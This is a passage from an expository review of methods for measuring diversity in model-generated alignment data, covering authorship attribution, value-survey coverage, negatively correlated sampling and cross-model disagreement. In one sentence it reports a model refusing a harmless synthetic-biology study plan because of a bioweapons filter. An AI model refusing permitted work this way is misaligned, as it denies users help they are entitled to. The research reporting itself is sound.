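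TRACE outperformed other classifiers on unseen genres when training data was scarce, but not when there was more of it. With three to five training books per model, its F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.27 at best for the older methods. With 10 to 35 books per model, its best F1 was 0.82, while a plain n-gram classifier reached 0.92. Shetty and colleagues call identifying the source of texts under 10,000 tokens an open problem, so the method isn't ready for single replies in an alignment corpus.

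### New tasks and new model versions

Modarres and colleagues also trained their classifier on three prompt sets and tested it on a fourth, and average accuracy was still 75.5 percent. Accuracy varied widely by task. In one of the held-out sets, the classifier identified which model wrote 95.3 percent of the arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9 percent of the rewritten passages and 39.4 percent of the texts that combined given sources. A model has much less freedom in how it writes when it rewrites a supplied passage than when it gives advice, which makes up much of alignment data. The figures for individual tasks are rough because each task had only 40 prompts.

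Model updates reduce attribution accuracy more than changes of domain do. Ko and colleagues adapt a language model to each of the five model families and assign a text to the family whose adapted model gives it the highest likelihood. Their method was 99.7 percent accurate on familiar domains and versions, and 98.0 percent accurate on new domains. On later versions of the same families, accuracy fell to 84.3 percent, and to 74.3 percent when the domain was also new.

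Recent models can attribute texts without any special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked other models who wrote each one, without listing the candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1 percent of the texts from the other eight companies. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

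### From accuracy to a number of sources

Accuracy figures are hard to compare when the number of candidates differs, but information theory can put them on one scale. Suppose, in a made-up example, that four generators each wrote a quarter of a corpus and a classifier labels 70 percent of the texts correctly. Its errors are spread evenly, so it assigns 10 percent of each generator's texts to each of the other three.

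Before seeing a label, the uncertainty about the author is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.36 bits

The label therefore carries 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 of a possible 2 bits. Since 2^0.64 ≈ 1.6, the four generators are as easy to tell apart as roughly 1.6 generators that the classifier never confuses.

This is the beta diversity from the first section, with the classifier's labels as the categories. The pooled corpus has four equally common labels, so gamma is 4. Alpha, the effective number of labels within a single generator's texts, is 2^1.36, or 2.56. Gamma divided by alpha is 4/2.56, again about 1.6.

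For a given accuracy, the classifier's label carries the least information when errors are spread evenly. If the classifier were still 70 percent accurate but confused only the first generator with the second, and the third with the fourth, the label would carry 1.12 bits, which corresponds to 2.2 sources. The figures below assume evenly spread errors, so they are minimums.

| Texts to tell apart | Chance | Accuracy | Distinguishable sources, at least |
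|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models (Sun and colleagues) | 20% | 97.1% | 4.2 of 5 |
| Eight model families, full replies (Modarres and colleagues) | 12.5% | 81.4% | 3.4 of 8 |
| Six public pretrained models (Suzuki and colleagues) | 16.7% | 85.0% | 3.1 of 6 |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 25% | 59.8% | 1.3 of 4 |
| One Llama model at five temperatures (Sun and colleagues) | 20% | 37.9% | 1.1 of 5 |
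| Three random seeds, same data (Suzuki and colleagues) | 33.3% | 46.1% | 1.04 of 3 |

The ranking makes sense, since models from different companies count as several sources, while four sizes of one model or five temperature settings count as little more than one. The exact values mean less, because each test used different texts and a different classifier. Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of words. A developer comparing two pools of generators should use the same classifier, the same prompts and texts of the same length for both.

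### High scores, low scores and verdicts

This score can differ from the number of verdicts in a corpus, as Corpus A and Corpus B show. Suppose four generators each have a favourite way to recommend a private warning, and those are the four replies of Corpus A. A classifier could learn to identify every generator, so the score would be four sources, though the corpus contains a single verdict. Now suppose four generators all use the template of Corpus B, and each recommends dismissal, a warning, forgiveness and a fine equally often. No classifier could beat 25 percent accuracy, so the score would be one source, though the corpus contains four verdicts.

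Attribution therefore measures only whether generators differ, not how. If each generator in Corpus B always recommended a verdict that no other generator recommended, the classifier would reach 100 percent accuracy from the verb alone. To test whether the generators differ in what they recommend, a developer can label the verdict in each reply, as in the previous section, and train a classifier on those labels alone. If that classifier beats chance, their recommendations differ. If only the classifier trained on the full text does, the generators may differ only in style.

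The known fingerprints are mostly stylistic. Dietrich notes that GPT-5.2 uses the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost invariably in political analysis. Desai and colleagues had their models explain each attribution, and the models cited Claude's spaces around dashes, GPT's missing commas before "and", and Gemini's stacked adjectives. Some habits come closer to judgment, such as Claude's tendency in opinion pieces to grant an opposing point before countering it, but that doesn't reveal which side the piece takes. Models can therefore be easy to tell apart and still give much the same answers, as when 80 to 90 percent of their metaphors for time use a river. In preference data, a recognizable style can also reveal which reply the judge chose, with consequences for safety training.

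A low score is harder to interpret. *FDLLM* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 90,000 English and Chinese texts by 20 older models and trained a classifier on part of them. The classifier's F1 was only 0.499 on a separate set of questions, where the models' answers were very similar. That similarity may explain the low score, but so may the translation of the Chinese answers by a language model, or the difference between these questions and the training data. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) found that rewriting can also shift an attribution from one model to another.

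A score near chance may also mean that the classifier is weak. On the same texts, Fable 5.2 named the right company 59.9 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 11.1 percent of the time. A developer who gets a score near chance should therefore run the same classifier on texts of the same length by models known to differ. If it can't separate those either, the developer can conclude little about the corpus from the low score.

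### Checking who wrote a corpus

A more straightforward use of attribution is to check whether a corpus comes from the models its documentation lists. Such records are often incomplete. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) audits a private pipeline that produces synthetic Japanese speech about handing over care. The audit could not establish the exact source of the data because the records used floating aliases, model names that a provider can point to a newer version at any time. The records also lacked version stamps for the speech generator and the code.

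A single attribution is weak evidence, but a batch of texts can show whether the stated shares are plausible. The illustrative classifier above is 70 percent accurate with four generators. If a generator's true share of the corpus is s, the classifier gives its label to 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.6s of the texts. If the documentation says that each generator wrote a quarter of the texts, but the classifier assigns 40 percent to the first one, that generator's estimated true share is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.6, or 50 percent. Counting labels without this correction makes a lopsided corpus look more balanced than it is. For example, a generator that wrote 90 percent of the texts would receive only 64 percent of the labels.

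This calculation assumes that the list of candidates is complete. An ordinary classifier assigns every text to one of the models it was trained on, even if a different model wrote it. Armstrong trained detectors on texts about financial risk by seven models, leaving out one model at a time. Given one text from the missing model and one from a known model, the detector rated the missing model's text as less familiar between 77 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. Shetty and colleagues' best method reached an F1 of only 0.58 on books by unseen models.

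Distillation, training one model on another's output, also makes a text's source harder to identify. Ko and colleagues compared texts from six distilled models with known teachers to texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini. For each model, the largest share of texts, between 63 and 94 percent, most resembled those of the true teacher's family. With the same three candidates, 85 percent of the texts by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with no reported teacher, most resembled Claude's. But when Fable 5.2 could name any company, it correctly attributed 77 percent of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot, so the resemblance doesn't make Kimi K2.6 a copy of Claude. Modarres and colleagues could also tell three distilled models from their teachers with 75 to 99.6 percent accuracy.

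The three best detectors in Desai and colleagues' study attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by the next Kimi model, K3, to Claude. A detector may name Claude because the text has Claude's traits, or because it can't identify the author and defaults to a familiar company. The detectors cited few distinctive Claude traits for most of the open-weight models they mistook for Claude, which suggests the second explanation. For K3 they did cite such traits, including dry wit, which suggests the first. Including K3 in a pool that already contains Claude may therefore add less stylistic variety than a developer would expect from an additional model.

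Knowing which model wrote a text also doesn't show whether the text is worth training on. Armstrong had a small model write 160 texts, kept half of them, retrained the model on that half, and repeated this for three rounds. One rule kept the texts that a source classifier could tie least confidently to a known model, and another kept those most predictable to a reference model. The two rules kept largely different texts, but the retrained models got worse at predicting human writing at nearly the same rate. With five runs per rule, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between them.

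## Comparing the values in a corpus with those of a surveyed population

Attribution can show that two generators write differently, but not that they express different values. To compare values, researchers can choose one or more dimensions in advance, such as religious versus secular, score every reply on them, and compare the scores with the choices people make when shown the same prompts. Because the human choices serve as a reference, this method can show that a corpus is narrow compared with a population, but it can't detect values the researchers didn't include.

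### Two dimensions of values

The usual dimensions come from the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people's values around the world for decades. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel applied factor analysis, a method that reduces many correlated answers to a few underlying dimensions, to ten indicators from the survey. These include the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion can be justified. Two dimensions accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries, and the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on them.

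The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values put reason and individual choice ahead of these. The second dimension runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. In the first section's example of a user struggling with a loss, the reply about faith is towards the traditional end.

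### What 15,000 people chose

For the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?" For each prompt, they had Llama 3.3 70B write short replies from different perspectives on a value dimension. They picked three by hand, one for each end of the dimension and one balanced reply. The fourth option was Llama's default reply. About 70 percent of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest used gender roles or individualism versus collectivism.

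The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, mostly in their own language, and chose a favourite reply to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A participant's score on a dimension was the average over their choices.

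In every country, the scores centred on 0.5 and spread widely enough that many people fell in each of the four quadrants. The countries looked much alike. The two dimensions separate nations well on questions about God and abortion, but did not separate them on questions about writing help and travel tips.

Some of the spread is probably noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if they were evenly split. A participant who chose at random among the three hand-picked replies would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 over seven prompts and 0.24 over three. A group of such participants would also centre on 0.5 and have members in all four quadrants. The average is better evidence than the spread, because it implies people chose traditional replies about as often as secular ones.

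The main analysis also leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default reply. Participants chose it 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices because the default was usually secular or self-expressive, which gave one end of the dimension two of the four options. With the default included, scores shift towards self-expression but stay balanced between traditional and secular. Still, most American choices went to the kind of reply that models already write. People may have liked it for reasons unrelated to values, and the survey can't separate those reasons from values.

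### Where 21 models fall

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced reply from the survey and judged which one better expressed, for example, secular-rational values. It made each comparison in both orders, and if the two decisions conflicted, the more confident one counted. The researchers tested GPT-4o on the replies they had labelled by hand for the survey. Across the five languages, it was right 80 to 84 percent of the time on the traditional dimension and 88 to 91 percent on the survival dimension.

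In English, nearly all the models scored in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. They mostly stayed there in French, Italian and Portuguese, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and free access and time savings in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating replies in one language and translating them into another might widen the range of values, but they didn't test this.

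The models' English scores matched 41 percent of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, not the share whose favourite reply a model would write. A person far more secular than any model therefore counts as matched, and one model with an unusually low score can raise the figure. The models also look more alike than people partly because each model's score averages at least three times as many prompts as a person's, which reduces the effect of chance. This doesn't explain why all the models fall in the same corner of the two-dimensional space.

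Value coverage is more useful to someone building a corpus. It is the share of prompts whose set of responses includes at least one expressing a given value. Zhang and colleagues used sets of four responses, the most that annotators usually see. When each model generated its four responses independently at a temperature of 1, coverage averaged 15 percent for traditional values and 30 percent for survival values. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature.

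Sampling more replies from the same model would raise coverage only slowly. If a model writes a traditional reply with probability p, four independent replies include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Coverage of 15 percent then implies a p of about 4 percent, and reaching 60 percent would take about 23 replies per prompt. The number needed in practice is probably higher, because traditional replies are more likely on some prompts than on others, so additional ones would mostly go to prompts that already have one.

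### Asking for different values

Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it with a single instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together, so it can make each differ from the others. The instruction names none of the four Inglehart-Welzel values, yet average coverage rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values.

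One example prompt is "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all open with "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. When asked for diverse values, it wrote one reply that treats procrastination as a sign the user needs a break, one that suggests talking through the task, one that proposes starting with five minutes of work, and one that defends slowing down.

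Negative correlation can't account for the whole gain. Suppose the model kept writing traditional replies at the same rate p on each prompt but spread them out so that no set contained two unless it had to. Coverage of a prompt would then be 4p, up to a maximum of 100 percent, compared with 1 − (1 − p)⁴ for independent draws. The ratio of the first to the second peaks at 1.46, when p is 25 percent. Spreading the replies out could therefore raise coverage of traditional values from 15 to at most 22 percent, and of survival values from 30 to at most 44 percent. The instruction must also have made the models write replies with these values more often. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that models have learned about a wide range of values but express only some of them by default. The mix of values in the corpus therefore comes partly from the instruction rather than from the models' default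 behavior.

### Learning values from the PRISM prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether wider coverage makes a difference once a model trains on the data. They used prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people from many countries talked to language models, often about contested topics, and rated the replies. The opening replies came from a pool of 21 models, so PRISM is the kind of mixed-source corpus that developers hope will be varied.

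They built three sets of candidate replies to about 6,000 PRISM prompts. One contained independent replies by Llama 3.3 70B, one the original replies from the 21 models, and one negatively correlated replies by Llama 3.3 70B alone. A GPT-4o judge then chose the reply in each set that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers used the results to steer two Llama models in four ways:

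- Prompting puts ten examples of chosen replies in the model's instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen replies.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer chosen replies over rejected ones.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that rewards new replies the judge favours.

Finally, the same judge compared the steered and original models' replies to new prompts. A win rate of 50 percent means the steering had no effect. The table gives the win rates for Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning and DPO.

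| Target value | One model, independent replies | 21 models | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Using 21 models instead of one added at most about three percentage points here, while changing the instruction given to a single model added 13 to 32. Across all four methods, both models and all four values, the negatively correlated replies beat the 21-model replies in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values.

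The likely reason is that when four replies express much the same values, the judge finds them tied and the procedure arbitrarily labels one as chosen. The model is then trained on a preference that carries no information about values, however many generators wrote the candidates.

The comparison with the 21 models isn't entirely fair. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the dataset, notes that those models were the frontier of 2023 and that their instructions limited replies to under 50 words, which leaves little space to express values. The contrast between the two Llama sets is cleaner because only the sampling differs. Using one judge for both labelling and testing is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that people would notice the change. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, this version of the judge scored 85.8 percent on the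 traditional dimension and 78.3 percent on the survival one.

Zhang and colleagues then collected the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each conversation opens with three negatively correlated replies and one default reply. Llama 3.3 70B generated all four, so their variety comes from the instruction rather than from a mix of models. A later section covers the same technique in teaching materials.

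### Turning survey answers into preference data

In negatively correlated sampling, the model determines which values count as diverse. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) instead took values from real people. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the 41 of its 59 question groups that concern how people ought to live, and dropped those about personal habits or facts, such as whether elections are fair. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

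For each respondent and question group, a language model receives the person's demographic details and answers. It writes five realistic requests for advice, each with a preferred reply that fits the answers and a dispreferred reply that takes a contrasting position. A second step expands the short replies to the length people expect from an assistant. To reduce the influence of any one generator, the pipeline picks the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2.

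Agarwal and colleagues tested how much of the survey information this process preserved, using 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A classifier given a respondent's survey answers identified the right country 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. For the synthetic data, they embedded the preferred and dispreferred replies and averaged the differences between the paired embeddings for each respondent. A classifier trained on these averages was 78.0 percent accurate. On the scale from the previous section, these accuracies correspond to at least 3.1 distinct sources in the survey and at least 2.2 in the synthetic data.

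The subtraction is meant to cancel local details, such as place names, that appear in both replies, but details that appear in only one remain. If preferred replies for Japanese respondents mention *oyakoko* (devotion to one's parents), the classifier could rely on that word even if the values did not differ. The generator also received the respondent's background, so its replies could reflect its associations with that person's country. A useful control would give the generator one person's demographics and another person's answers, and test which of the two the classifier recovers.

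To test for variety within countries, Agarwal and colleagues compared the distances between respondents in the survey with those in the synthetic data. The two distributions differed by about 5 percent of the average distance. They had first divided each set of distances by its own mean, because the survey answers and the embeddings are on different scales. The test therefore has the same weakness as Graph Entropy. If the generators had made all the respondents half as different from one another, the result would have been the same.

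They also tested for template collapse, in which a generator gives similar people the same scenario, for instance one stock dilemma for every elderly Japanese man who values family. They grouped respondents with similar demographics and values and compared the requests written for them. Of 150,070 pairs, only 3.3 percent had a cosine similarity above 0.75. To check this threshold, they printed two Zimbabwean requests that score exactly 0.75. In one, a person with elderly parents on a family farm asks whether they may put the family before military service. In the other, a mother of two asks what to do if the country called on her to fight. The stories differ but pose the same moral dilemma, partly by design, since both come from one survey question. The test is therefore evidence that the scenarios vary, not that the dilemmas do. It also covers only the requests, not the replies, which express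 the values.

In a manual check of 50 randomly chosen examples, 98 percent agreed with the respondent's survey answers. Some local details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B model for each of the five countries and compared its answers with GLOBE, an older survey of managers that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions. The average error fell by 15.7 percent (Japan) to 27.7 percent (India). To test whether the survey answers mattered, they generated Indian data with the same pipeline from PersonaHub's invented personas. With about 5,000 training examples each, the persona-based data cut the error by 7.0 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the survey-based data.

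The trained models were nevertheless much more alike than the countries. The average distance between GLOBE profiles is 0.494 for the five countries and 0.089 for the five models, or 18 percent as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept up to 30 percent of the distance between countries. A corpus can therefore contain differences in values that training mostly removes, and measuring only the corpus would miss this.

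### Which values and which people

The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions are broad, but they don't capture many disagreements, such as those among Corpus B's four verdicts. Neither a private warning nor a dismissal has much to do with religion, national pride or tolerance, so a judge allowed to declare ties would probably declare one every time. A dimension running from leniency to punishment would separate the two corpora, because Corpus B's verdicts range from forgiveness to dismissal, while Corpus A's four warnings all fall in between. Researchers have to choose dimensions that suit the prompts, as with the value profiles for clinical decisions in the next section.

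Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that it affects their two findings differently. If models can't learn even these broad dimensions from a dataset, the dataset is inadequate whatever other values exist. The finding that negatively correlated sampling works is weaker, because they showed it only on these dimensions.

Other methods don't need preset dimensions. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) identifies the features on which replies in a preference dataset differ, which shows what preferences the dataset can measure before annotators' choices are considered. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) embeds human answers to a task and measures coverage, the share of them that lie close to a model's answer. Five models covered 35 to 47 percent of human answers on average, depending on the task, while an equally large sample of other people's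 answers covered 89 percent. Pooling the models' answers gave diminishing gains and never matched the human sample.

In their study, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage from 21 to 50 percent for unusual uses of everyday objects. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because a model can list more uses for a rope without changing its default values. The embedding method also can't show which values the missing answers express.

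The survey is also limited because participants chose among four replies that Llama had written to somebody else's question, so a person who wanted something else had to pick the closest one. In a pilot, about 200 people per country could write their own replies, and the two dimensions still stood out, but the samples weren't representative.

One alternative is to give models the original survey questions and place their answers on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) did this with 12 models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* and found that the noise from random sampling and rewording exceeded the differences between models in 42 percent of model-question pairs. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, however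 they were worded. Scoring ordinary replies, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids these refusals but depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge labelled few replies as traditional, so it can't often have mistaken secular replies for traditional ones. It may have missed some traditional replies, in which case true coverage is somewhat above 15 percent.

The choice of reference population matters as much as the scoring. The YouGov samples represent all adults, whereas the Community Alignment annotators were meant to resemble people who use generative AI, and in practice were more educated and, in India, 69 percent male. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by the political scientists Alemán and Woods that World Values Survey scores may not be comparable across countries outside advanced post-industrial democracies, because the questions don't measure the same thing everywhere.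 This problem affects PLURAL more than Community Alignment, because PLURAL's data are based on the survey answers.

Even with an agreed population, a developer has to decide whether the corpus should match the proportions of views in that population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims for a match but describes this as one of several forms of pluralism. Value coverage measures variety but not balance, so one traditional reply in every set of four gives full coverage whether 5 or 50 percent of people would choose it. A corpus that matches the population also includes views the developer may not want to teach. For example, if a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains replies that argue for that view.

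## Agreement and disagreement between models on the same cases

The survey method requires choosing dimensions in advance, and the usual two have little to do with an expense claim. A developer can avoid this choice by giving every candidate generator the same cases and comparing their verdicts. Labelling the replies by verdict, as a reader did earlier for Corpus A and Corpus B, keeps differences in wording from affecting the comparison. The same design works for judges, where each judge sees the same pairs of replies and picks a winner from each pair.

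A model can also give different answers to the same case on different runs. Each model should therefore answer every case several times, so that the developer can check whether two models differ more than two runs of the same model do.

### Scenarios that force a trade-off

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a very large comparison of this kind in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They compared 12 models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI, to find gaps in the documents that companies write to govern their models' behavior. Their theory was that models diverge where those documents are unclear.

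Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had a model write a user's question for each pair that sets the two values against each other. In the question for "task adherence" and "business optimization", the user wants a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Neutral questions rarely push models to extremes, so the model also wrote two slanted versions of each question, one strongly favoring each value, which tripled the number of questions. After Zhang and colleagues discarded refusals and unfinished attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

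Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the test questions. The researchers used three models because each wrote in a different style and tended toward different topics, so questions from only one would have been less varied. The models' safety filters also reduced variety by blocking many requests for dangerous scenarios, which left serious chemical and biological risks underrepresented.

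About 300,000 scenarios were at least 0.4 apart in an embedding space, a distance Zhang and colleagues considered large enough to draw different behavior from models. The distance is a loose guide to whether two scenarios pose different dilemmas. The two scenarios in their sample pair at 0.4 probably pose the same one. In both, a parent who grew up with an absent father has been offered a startup job with 70- to 80-hour weeks and has a child who wants them to coach soccer.

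Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values in a scenario, with seven sample strategies running from extreme opposition (0) to extreme favor (6). It then placed all 12 replies on both scales. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the replies' positions on each scale, whichever is larger. A score of 1.5 or more counts as high and means that at least two models are at least 3 points apart on that scale.

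This kind of score ranks the two example corpora correctly. Suppose the value is leniency, and dismissal scores 0, a fine 2, a warning 4 and forgiveness 6. The four scores in Corpus A are then all 4, with a standard deviation of 0. Those in Corpus B are 0, 2, 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.24.

The score is much less sensitive to a lone dissenter than to an even split. If six models score 3 and six score 0, the standard deviation is 1.5, but if eleven score 3 and one scores 0, it is 0.83. With 12 models, a single dissenter reaches the threshold only if it scores at the opposite end of the scale from the others. A developer deciding whether to add one unusual generator should look at its distance from each of the other models. Zhang and colleagues separately counted how often each model was at least 4 points from nine or more of the others, and Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met this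 criterion most often.

At least two models disagreed on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most models disagreed on more than 70,000. Models from the same company tended to favor the same values. Claude models stressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models stressed efficiency, and Gemini stressed emotional depth, though the companies did not differ clearly on some values, such as business effectiveness. Five generators from one company will therefore probably produce fewer distinct verdicts than five from different companies.

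There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The scoring prompt labelled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it, so a scorer that expects caution from Claude could have found it there. Models can also behave differently without disagreeing about values. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology because of a filter meant to stop bioweapons. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully every time on questions with conflicting values, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so only 35 percent of the time, mostly because it asked a clarifying question. A corpus with replies from both models would contain two conversational habits, even though the models may agree about the conflict itself.

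### Value profiles from clinical decisions

A disagreement score doesn't show which considerations the models weigh differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred this from models' choices in 50 medical dilemmas they built, each with two recommendations that physician reviewers accepted as reasonable. Each recommendation has a tag for each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). A tag is +1 if the recommendation promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice.

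Subtracting the second recommendation's tags from the first's gives four differences, Δ, for each case. The researchers then fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where p is how often a decision-maker picks the first recommendation. Someone who keeps choosing what the patient wants, whatever it costs the other principles, gets a large w_A. A last step turns the four weights into shares that add up to 1, which make up the value profile.

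Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered once. The physicians' pooled answers put 43.7 percent of the weight on autonomy, while four models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, put between 6.1 and 12.8 percent on it.

Chandak and colleagues compared profiles by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of two profiles' average minus the average of their entropies. It is 0 for identical profiles. If one profile puts 44 percent on autonomy, another puts 10 percent, and each divides the rest evenly, their divergence is 0.11 with base-2 logarithms and 0.08 with natural ones. The average over all pairs was 0.0998 for the models and 0.1135 for the physicians, which Chandak and colleagues describe as no evidence of a monoculture among models.

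The paper rightly does not claim that the models and physicians are equally varied. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so the models could be less than half as varied as the physicians or a third more varied. Each average also includes some noise because there are only 50 cases. A statistical test could not distinguish 14 of the 25 physicians from someone who weighs all four principles equally.

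The profiles also depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed on 59 percent of the tags on average. With the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, though the ranking of models by distance from the physicians mostly held. I trust the method more for comparing decision-makers than for describing any one of them.

In the typical case, 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times. The physicians split much more, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option was chosen by more than 70 percent of them. In ecologists' terms, alpha diversity (variety within a model) was close to zero for each model, and whatever variety the pool had was beta diversity (differences between models). Adding models is therefore useful here.

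The text of the replies would not reveal this. On average, a model's explanations mentioned 86 percent of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally, before the model made its usual choice. A program that extracts and counts opinions could therefore credit a single model with considerations on both sides, even though the model nearly always chooses the same side.

### Agreement beyond chance

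The clinical cases have no right answer. Where there is one, raw agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree simply by both being right. Suppose two models answer questions with two options, and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, so they would agree on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 94 percent, the chance-adjusted agreement is

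(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

If two models each answer 90 percent of two-option questions correctly and agree on 94 percent, their agreement beyond chance is two thirds of the maximum possible. Both are right on 87 percent of questions, both are wrong on 7 percent, and only one is right on 6 percent. When one errs, the other also errs 70 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if their errors were independent. For two equally accurate models on two-option questions, this chance-adjusted agreement equals the correlation between their errors, which also matters for judges, discussed below.

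*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure. With more than two options, the simple version counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers, and it ignores their confidence. The extended version, CAPA, keeps the formula but defines observed agreement as the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own probabilities.

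For value questions, chance agreement has to be calculated from how often each model gives each verdict. If two models each recommend a warning in 90 percent of personnel cases and dismissal in the rest, they agree 82 percent of the time by chance. If their observed agreement is also 82 percent, their chance-adjusted agreement is zero. That can suggest independence, even though 90 percent of their combined corpus consists of warnings and its effective number of verdicts is 1.4. Chance-adjusted agreement detects whether two models respond alike to the details of a case, so a corpus builder also needs the pooled verdict shares to detect a shared lean.

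### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

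*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60 percent on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33 percent if they picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. The rate was higher for models that shared a company or base architecture, and for more accurate models even when they shared neither. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Listing both as generators of a corpus would overstate its diversity on these questions.

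The random baseline is too easy to beat, for much the same reason as the unrelated prompts in the Hivemind study. Question writers include wrong options that look right, and people choose those too. Some of the gap between 33 and 60 percent therefore comes from tempting wrong options rather than similarity between models. Measuring how much would require people's wrong answers to the same questions.

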